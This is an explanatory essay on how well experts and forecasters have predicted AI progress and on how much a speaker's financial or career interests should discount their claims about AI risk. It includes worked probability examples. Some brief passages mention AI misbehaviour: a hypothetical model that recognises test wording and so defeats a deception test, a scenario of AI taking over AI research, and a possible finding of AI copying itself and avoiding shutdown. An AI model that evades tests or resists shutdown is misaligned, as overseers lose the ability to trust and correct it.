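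Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but this was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

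Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table combines his results with the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which cover predictions made since 2000. "General AI" means attempts to build a machine with human-level abilities in all areas, rather than one that does a particular job.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Median date for human-level AI |
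|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 2101 |

Researchers on general AI had the most to gain if it was near, and their median predicted date for its arrival was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. Incentives could explain this gap, but so could at least three other explanations that Grace (2015) considers in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, researchers on general AI may know more about it, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is less likely to choose it as a career. Grace found it hard to imagine that this last explanation played no part. She hoped the spread of dates within each group might show which explanation was right, but all three fitted it about equally well.

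We can't yet score a median forecast of 2033. Past failures aren't much help either, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can fail. Fifteen predictions in the collection had failed by 2012, but a sceptic who said in 1970 that human-level AI would take until 2200 could not have been among them, however wrong he was. Questions with short deadlines are fairer, because a forecast can then turn out to be too low as well as too high.

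### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields. Others were *superforecasters*, people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests, who presumably had less at stake in AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

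| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On these questions, the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it even more. If the experts' interests had led them to exaggerate progress, their forecasts should have been too high. Listeners who discounted the experts here because of their ties to AI would have made their own forecasts worse.

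The climate questions suggest that the experts' advantage on AI may come from enthusiasm for the technologies they study rather than skill. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate only for AI, which advanced quickly.

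Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue.

The tournament also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more worried forecasters were about as accurate as the others, so their record isn't evidence for or against the view that safety researchers have talked themselves into their fears. Many of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, however, so the result is only a rough guide to who understands AI best.

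### A panel that includes company staff

The institute began a larger project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI every month. They include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry or on policy. The differences between these groups' answers were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 passed the usual threshold for significance, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

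This agrees with the opinion surveys, in which industry and academia had the same median answer to the extinction question. It also extends the result to the speed of progress, where company staff have a clearer interest. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so their opinions could again be unusual without this showing in the industry median.

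The gap between the panel and the heads of the companies is much larger. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel rejected. Financial incentives could explain the gap, since leaders own far more shares than their staff do and speak to investors. Career choice could also explain it, since people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start or run an AI company.

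So far, the panel has mostly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the model beat the 2026 forecast by about three problems. The forecast was still badly wrong, because the model had already reached the score predicted for the end of 2030.

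Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel forecast the longest programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

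In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected much less from AI than the experts did, but by 2026 they expected it to advance sooner. Their median date for AI that could complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. They gave 2047, and the experts 2050, for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. As far as anyone knows, superforecasters don't own unusual amounts of AI stock. Their change of mind shows that a short timeline can be explained without a financial interest, since several years of underestimating AI would be enough to prompt it.

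### Scoring people who are worried

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, better tests the charge against people worried about AI. Its 421 forecasters answered questions about 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain timelines this short, since most of the forecasters were afraid of what they expected. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

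| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

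These forecasters were good at predicting how AI would do on tests of its abilities, and their large errors were usually underestimates. Their worst error about AI companies was underestimating revenue by almost half. They also overestimated how much the public would share their concern about technology, a mistake one might expect from people who spend their time worrying about AI. But forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

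Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts rapid and dangerous progress. This is a reason to examine the scoring, but most of the answers are public numbers that anyone can check.

The survey's questions about danger are harder to check because OpenAI rated its own models. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating, from "medium" to "high", of the risk that its models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The forecasters, though worried about AI, therefore underestimated this sign of danger, at least as OpenAI measured it. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report such results. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so another of the survey's questions has no answer.

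### Insiders and sceptics who named a date

Predictions by well-known individuals look much worse than those of the panel or the survey. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judges this false "in the relevant sense" and says the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Anthropic sells a model that writes code, so the error was in the direction that suited Amodei's interests. A more lenient grader might count lines, but would have to rely on Anthropic's own figures for code written inside the company.

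Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor marks this mostly false. Another insider's bold prediction was correct by one measure. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for the Mythos preview was about three hours at an 80% success rate, which would make him wrong, but at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, which would make him right.

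People who warn about AI have also expected too much of it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage seemed likely to arrive in 2025. Taylor calls this likely false because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage was predicting a capability, which can exist for some time before anyone uses it. OpenAI's decision to raise its weapons rating that year is some evidence for his forecast.

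Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to keep his right to criticise the company, published *AI 2027* with colleagues at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. The scenario describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it then raised to nearer 75%. At 65% of the pace, a milestone that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three years. The group was grading its own work, but its result is easier to believe because a higher score would have helped its reputation.

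Sceptics have had mixed results too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with Brundage for a bet about 2027. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI, so the forecast was in line with his interests, but Taylor still judges it correct. Taylor's own sceptical forecast failed. In 2023 she wrote that AI might well solve a certain word puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She now says that she underestimated how fast language models would improve.

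### Why the errors point both ways

Most of the predictions that Taylor graded overestimated AI, while the tournament and the panel underestimated it. These results are compatible because Taylor collected notable predictions, which are more likely to come from people who expect dramatic progress next year. Suppose that 1,000 people forecast an AI's score on a test, and the score turns out to be 33%. Half say less than 14%, but 50 say more than 60%. The group as a whole guessed too low, but a journalist who quoted only the 50 highest forecasts would conclude that forecasters overestimate AI.

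Selected examples can therefore support almost any accusation. A critic of Anthropic can quote Amodei on code, and a defender can quote Schrittwieser, since both men stood to gain from rapid progress. To test whether company staff lean further towards their interests than other people do, someone would have to collect everyone's forecasts on the same questions in advance and publish the scores by employer. The panel has the necessary forecasts, but it includes 20 people from the leading companies, so only a large difference would show up clearly.

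Scores on questions about the next year or two are also very weak evidence about extinction. Suppose one expert gives extinction by 2100 a 25% chance and another gives it 1%, with each spreading the risk evenly over 75 years. The first expert would give humanity a 98% chance of surviving the next five years, and the second would give it more than 99.9%. Five safe years would therefore favour the second expert by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. If the first expert thinks the danger will begin only when AI surpasses humans, safe years before then would not favour either expert.

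Timeline forecasts are easier to score, and the next large set of tournament questions can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

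## How much a speaker's motive should count

Legislators and voters have to decide whom to believe about AI long before anyone can check most of the forecasts. A speaker's financial interest seems relevant to that decision, whether the speaker owns shares in a frontier AI company or raises money by warning about AI.

A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to take her word for something than when they can check it. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in her company says that a certain test can't detect deception, because the model can recognize from the wording of the questions that it is being tested. Anyone with access to the model can change the wording and see what happens, and her shares won't affect the result. If she says only that she has worked on these models for five years and isn't worried, her listeners have to decide how much to trust her, and her shares are relevant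 to that decision.

### Explaining a mistake before finding one

The *genetic fallacy* is the error of judging a claim true or false purely by where it came from. The writer C. S. Lewis named one form of it *Bulverism*, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent became so silly. Lewis published a short version of his essay on Bulverism in a magazine in 1941 and read a longer one to Oxford's Socratic Club in 1944, according to a reader's note on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

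In Lewis's example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't test that suspicion by studying the man's psychology. The friend has to "work through the sum" (Lewis, reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). The man's wish to be rich matters only if the sum is wrong, in which case it may explain the mistake.

Lewis also observed that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist explains his own beliefs by reasons but his opponents' beliefs only by other kinds of cause. A company engineer does this if he says that campaigners fear AI because donors pay them to, but that he is calm because he understands the technology.

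*Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that called warnings about all-powerful AI a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial argued that such talk "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that those giving the warnings include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and that *Nature* can't have had comparable expertise on the other side. It is fair to ask whether the warnings help technology companies, but even if they do, that doesn't show that Russell is wrong.

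The charge of genetic fallacy has limits too. Nobody can calculate the risk from advanced AI the way anyone can finish the bank customer's sum, because some of the figures concern machines that don't exist yet. Most readers can't follow even the parts that experts have worked out, so they have to rely on what experts tell them, which makes it relevant how the experts came to say it.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, explain why an argument's form doesn't settle how strong it is. "Ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them" has the same form as "this drug is safe because 50 studies in a leading medical journal found no side effects", but the first argument is silly and the second is fairly reasonable. Similarly, "don't listen to her, the company pays her" is a bad reply to a mathematical proof but a decent reply to an advertisement.

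### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five things an outsider could look at when two experts disagree about a subject she can't judge herself: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records. He concludes that she may trust one expert more if she has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

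Disputes about AI rarely meet Goldman's conditions, because both sides usually have some interest and an outsider usually has other evidence to consider. She can learn a little even from arguments she doesn't fully understand. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. The same caution applies to company spokespeople and full-time campaigners, who get a lot of practice at arguing their case.

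He also worries about a bias that affects a whole field, because then every expert the outsider consults in it will share the bias. AI safety researchers could all overstate the danger to attract funding, and AI researchers in general could understate it because they enjoy their work.

Other philosophers are less hopeful than Goldman. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders who try to judge which expert is more reliable won't consistently end up with better-justified opinions. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may be biased, a situation much like the public debate about AI. These are good reasons for an outsider to treat her conclusions as tentative, but she can still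 ask how likely each expert would have been to say the same thing if the facts were different.

### Putting numbers on a motive

Hahn and colleagues treat a speaker's reliability as part of the likelihood ratio, because a motive can change how likely she is to make a statement, both when it is true and when it is false.

Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and a reader starts by giving high danger a 20% chance. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the danger would be high in 200 and low in 800. An expert with no stake in the answer tells her the danger is low. He would say this 90% of the time if the danger is low and 30% of the time if it is high, so he says it in 720 of the 800 low-danger cases and 60 of the 200 high-danger ones. The danger is high in 60 of the 780 cases in which she hears this reassurance, so her estimate falls from 20% to 7.7%.

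Now suppose that the expert has a strong interest in reassuring people. The probability that she says the danger is low is 0.95 if it is low and 0.85 if it is high. The reader would hear her say so in 760 low-danger cases and 170 high-danger ones, so the reader's estimated chance of high danger falls only from 20% to 18.3%.

The expert's motive leads her to say "low" in almost any circumstances, so her statement provides almost no evidence about the risk. As Hahn and colleagues explain, a statement has no effect if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the speaker is equally likely to make it whether it is true or false. It supports the opposite conclusion only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. That isn't true of this expert, so a listener who becomes more worried on hearing her is making a mistake.

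One important exception is when the danger itself prompts the reassurance. A company may face no questions about its models until they misbehave and it has to calm reporters. If companies issued public reassurances in 95% of high-danger cases and 50% of low-danger ones, a reassurance would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of high danger from 20% to 32%. But a critic who argues this way needs evidence about when companies speak, not just evidence that they have something to gain.

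Readers can't easily tell how much to discount a particular expert. Hahn and colleagues use a model that represents the speaker's reliability separately from the claim. In a simplified version, the expert either judges as well as the disinterested expert or would reassure people regardless of what she knew, and the reader doesn't know which. The table shows the reader's estimate after the expert gives a reassurance.

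| Chance that the expert would reassure people whatever she knew | Reader's estimate that danger is high |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 14.6% |
| 80% | 18.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

In the experiments and the studies of other professions, interests usually shifted opinions but did not fully determine them. The upper rows therefore seem more realistic for an ordinary researcher giving her own opinion. The bottom row suits a spokesman reading a statement that the company's lawyers wrote.

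Several interested experts can provide as much evidence as one disinterested expert if they judge independently. Ten independent reassurances from experts with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 would lower the reader's estimate to 7.6%. But Goldman shows that a colleague's agreement adds nothing if the colleague is as likely to repeat the expert's opinion when it is wrong as when it is right. Ten employees who own shares in the same company, eat lunch together and read the same internal reports provide more evidence than one of them would alone, but less than ten independent experts would.

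### Warnings against one's own interest

People find a statement more convincing when it could harm the person who makes it. American courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they admit some for this reason. The same arithmetic shows when the risk of harm to the speaker is a good reason to believe the statement.

Let the interested expert say that the danger is high. She would do so with probability 0.15 if it is high, since her interest usually keeps her reassuring, and with probability 0.01 if it is low. The reader hears this warning in 30 of the 200 high-danger cases and 8 of the 800 low-danger ones, so her estimate jumps from 20% to 79%. (If the expert always says one thing or the other, she now reassures people in 99% of low-danger cases instead of 95%. That would change the effect of her reassurance only slightly, from 18.3% to 17.7%.)

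If the probability of a false alarm is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the reader hears 30 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so her estimate rises only to 43%. The expert's interest and the expert's chance of warning about a real danger are the same in both examples. The difference of four percentage points in the false-alarm rate determines whether the reader ends up thinking high danger is probable or improbable.

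A disinterested expert who always either warns or reassures would warn in 140 high-danger cases and 80 low-danger ones, so a reader who heard the warning would put the probability of high danger at 64%. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest may therefore be stronger or weaker evidence than a neutral expert's warning. People who say "she has millions in shares, so it must be true" are assuming a very low false-alarm rate that they haven't measured.

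A founder who profits from sounding alarming is more likely to give a false alarm than an employee who will lose her job for it. It therefore matters whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest, but this is often unclear for staff at frontier companies. Fame, anger at a former manager or the approval of friends could also make a false alarm more likely.

Selection matters even more. The 79% is right for an expert the reader picked before the expert spoke, but the public hears from employees because they warn. If a company has 5,300 employees and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 53 will do so even when the danger is low. Someone at the company will almost certainly warn the public either way, so a single warning is very weak evidence that the danger is high. Readers would learn more from the number of employees who warned, or from what a randomly chosen employee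 would say in confidence.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why a speaker's identity can stop mattering. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and verifies the references, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

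The reasoning is causal. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. An expert's belief is useful because it suggests that such evidence exists. A listener who has the evidence in front of her no longer needs the clue. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, expert) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say that one fact *screens off* another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the estimate. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. An observer who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If the observer knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change it.

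A speaker's motive is irrelevant once we know that the argument is sound. If an engineer looked for a proof because she owned shares, and the proof is valid, her shares have no bearing on whether its conclusion is true. The same applies to a safety campaigner's salary.

Yudkowsky accepts that listeners can never ignore authority completely, because an experienced expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that a listener wouldn't think to ask about, and because some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. In the comments, a reader named Robin adds that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agrees. He also says that so many observations bear on climate change that a layperson who tries to check everything will do even worse than one who tries to choose the right authority. Much of the debate about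 AI danger is similar. It involves fewer observations, but a reader still has to judge long arguments about unfamiliar machines.

A speaker can also mislead people who check every step by choosing which evidence to show them. Suppose a company publishes three sound safety tests, all of which its model passed. A safe model passes each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time, independently of the other tests. A reader who starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous should lower her estimate to 4.1% if the company ran only those three tests. If it ran ten and published three that the model passed, she should lower it only to 19.1%, because even a dangerous model would pass at least three of ten about 95% of the time.

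A company could publish the same pages whether it was reporting all its results or only the good ones. To interpret those pages, readers need to know something about the company, such as whether it profits from good results and whether it promised in advance to publish every result. Campaigners can also select evidence, for example by circulating only the three most alarming transcripts out of 10,000.

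### Does explaining a belief refute it?

Philosophers call an argument *debunking* if it attacks a belief by explaining how somebody came to hold it. A debunking argument about a company engineer might go like this:

1. Her job caused her to believe that the danger is low.
2. Her job would have caused this belief whether or not the danger was low.
3. If the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, the fact that someone holds the belief is no evidence for it.
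4. So the engineer's belief is no evidence that the danger is low.

The conclusion doesn't say that the danger is high, so even a successful debunking leaves the question where it was before the engineer spoke.

Whether an engineer's job caused her belief is an empirical question, and anyone who claims it did needs evidence about her in particular. The equal medians in industry and academia don't suggest that jobs caused the beliefs of most industry researchers, and some company staff held their opinions before they joined. It is even harder to show that the job would have caused her belief *regardless of the truth*. The job can give her a reason to feel reassured, but it can also give her access to unpublished results. If the danger were high, those results might have frightened her despite her shares in the company.

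The third premise is close to the point about likelihood ratios, and it seems right for other people's testimony. Philosophers disagree more about what the engineer herself should do when she learns where her belief came from. They often cite the example of G. A. Cohen, who studied philosophy at Oxford. He noticed that Oxford students of his generation generally accepted a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students generally rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

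In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that discovering how one came to hold a belief is a special kind of reason for giving it up. If Cohen should worry, the reason may simply be that equally able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, which he could have known without thinking about his own education. An engineer at a frontier company could similarly worry that well-informed people elsewhere disagree with her and ask whether they have noticed something she missed, and her biography might give her little further reason for doubt.

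In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova argues that learning what influenced a belief should reduce our confidence in it to the extent that it gives us good reason, independent of the disputed belief, to think we are mistaken. This rule doesn't undermine every belief, because every belief has origins and most origins are no sign of error. The engineer would have such a reason if she learned that shareholders in her field usually misread failed tests, but probably not if she learned only that she might think differently had she grown up in another city.

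Nathan Ballantyne points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) that people who dismiss their opponents as biased usually assume they are less biased themselves. This assumption is often unsafe, because psychologists have found that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. If a campaigner sees no sign that his salary has influenced his thinking, that is weak evidence that it hasn't, because people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

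Scott Alexander's objections to bias arguments are more practical. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), he observes that a critic could accuse him of conservative bias, as a well-off white man, or of liberal bias, as an atheist psychiatrist near San Francisco. Critics can nearly always find or invent a bias that favours either answer. It is also unclear whether having a stake should count against a person. In a debate about whether to expel the Jews from medieval England, a Jew would have had far more at stake than the king, but distrusting him for that reason would have been perverse. People with a stake in a question may know more about it, as well as having more reason to want a particular answer.

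Alexander thinks that accusing someone of bias is fair when it tells listeners something surprising (for example, that a drug's maker ran the study that found it effective), when someone can measure the bias, or when a less biased source is available. By these standards, accusing frontier-company staff of bias is fairer if the accuser mentions that someone's fortune depends on a share price, or points readers to outside tests of the same model. It is less fair if the accuser says only that everyone in Silicon Valley is in love with technology.

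### Must the accuser discount herself too?

Suppose a professor says that the engineer's shares discredit her, and the engineer replies that the professor has a book to sell. Fairness requires applying the same standard to both, but one person's judgement may still deserve a larger discount. The engineer may have $44 million at stake, and the professor a few thousand dollars. However, the experiments left it unclear whether larger stakes produce more bias, so it would be rash to say that the engineer's judgement is thousands of times worse.

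The professor may still need to discount her own opinion for motive, even though she has examined her reasons for it. She takes the engineer's opinion on trust, but she can judge her own reasons directly, so she doesn't have to guess from her motives whether those reasons are good. However, if an interest led her to read ten papers that supported her and skip ten that didn't, she is like the reader who saw three tests out of ten, except that she made the selection herself. She could check every step of her argument without learning what she left out.

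Discounting one's own judgment can change it considerably. Suppose the professor and the engineer both start by putting the chance of high danger at 20%, and after years of work the engineer puts it at 5% and the professor at 50%. If both decide that their own interests account for half of the change, measured in log odds, the engineer should move to about 10% and the professor to about 33%. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 23. If each discounts only the other's judgment, the gap doesn't change.

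Nobody has a good way to tell whether "half" is the right amount. A more modest exercise is for each of them to imagine the other with the same job and salary but the opposite opinion. If the professor would have praised the engineer's honesty had she sounded alarmed, the professor isn't really bothered by her shares. People often judge experts by whether they agree with them. Nicholson, in *We Only Trust Experts If They Agree with Us*, describes research on topics such as nuclear waste and gun control, in which people tended to count a scientist as an expert only when the scientist took the view that suited them.

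Alexander recommends looking for one's own biases, because people know themselves better than strangers do and are less likely to invent accusations against themselves. They can also do something about what they find. He suspects that he dislikes communism partly because communists have treated him badly, so he looks for good books by communists. A safety researcher could spend a month studying the best arguments that AI will be easy to control, and an engineer could do the same with the best arguments that it won't be.

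### Two claims that suit the speaker

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says that no compelling argument shows that AI will have catastrophic goals by default. This is a claim about published arguments, so a reader with enough training can examine them and ignore his salary. Other readers have to rely on his word, but he was already optimistic in 2019, before he worked there. What he said then deserves nearly as much weight as a disinterested expert's opinion, although it is old. His more recent statement adds only a little. He has since had access to unreleased models and might have changed his mind if they had frightened him, but he might also have found it harder to say so as an employee.

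Emily Bender calls the companies' warnings unsubstantiated, and after co-writing *The AI Con*, she would find it awkward to say otherwise. If she would say this however good the companies' evidence was, her word alone gives a reader almost no reason to believe it. But the reader can check what the companies have published. If that evidence is weak, Bender is right, regardless of what she earns from her book.

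Readers could accept both statements and still be unsure how dangerous AI is. Shah denies that there is a compelling argument for catastrophe *by default*, but a catastrophe could still happen without being the default outcome. A warning that nobody has substantiated in public may also be true, and a company may have evidence it hasn't released. Discovering that Shah or Bender was biased would not supply the missing evidence.

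### Making motives matter less

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It helps most when it includes details listeners can use, such as the size of a shareholding, the date when the speaker can sell, or the donor behind a grant. But a listener who learns that an expert owns $10 million in shares still doesn't know how often such experts raise false alarms or give false reassurance, so she knows she should adjust her estimate but not by how much.

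A company can remove some conflicts of interest by paying its risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, but if the cash is worth less than the shares, good people may take other jobs. An evaluator without shares can also more easily convince outsiders. Inside the company, though, a colleague who owns shares might be more persuasive, because everyone can see that the delay she proposes would cost her money too.

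Giving up shares leaves other influences in place, including a salary, friends at work and the wish to think well of one's career. A promise to donate the shares is a weaker safeguard against bias than not having any. The employee no longer gains personally from a higher share price, but she still wants her favourite charities to receive $10 million rather than $1 million.

Bets give people a reason to be accurate and force both sides to say exactly what they expect. They work well for predictions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date, but badly for extinction, because nobody would be around to collect. The sceptic can get round this by paying first. Suppose he gives a worried researcher $100 today, and she repays him in ten years if humanity survives. If she would normally pay 4% interest a year, she would owe about $148. If she sees a 20% chance that she will never have to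 repay, she should be willing to promise up to $185. But someone who saw no danger and was willing to borrow at 6.3% would accept the same terms, so her agreeing to the bet might show only that she needed the money.

Outside evaluators can address the problem of selected evidence by registering a list of tests in advance and publishing all the results, so readers know whether they are seeing three tests out of three or three out of ten. But evaluators have interests too. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly, and who needs to testify strongly to be hired again. An evaluator whose only customers are frontier companies is in a similar position. It would help if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluator.

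Opponents can also work together in an *adversarial collaboration*. They agree in advance on questions and methods, so each side can object to choices that would favour the other. This is useful in a field with few neutral experts because it doesn't require any.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant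 spent 31.

During the project, the worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The discussions didn't cause all of the fall among the worried participants. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

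The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they changed their views so little. They also largely agreed on whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

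Each group also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. In the institute's example, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

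The two groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

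The institute leaves open whether motivated reasoning played a part. The worried participants came through a network that funds work on AI risk, so a critic could argue that their careers kept them from changing their forecasts more. That argument is harder to make about the superforecasters, whose median forecast also hardly changed, because their incomes presumably didn't depend on AI being safe. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This might reflect the influence of colleagues, but the institute thinks it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence.

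Adversarial collaborations in other fields have also produced few conversions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought the work had shown when each side's theory holds. That would be a useful result for AI as well, even if nobody switched sides.

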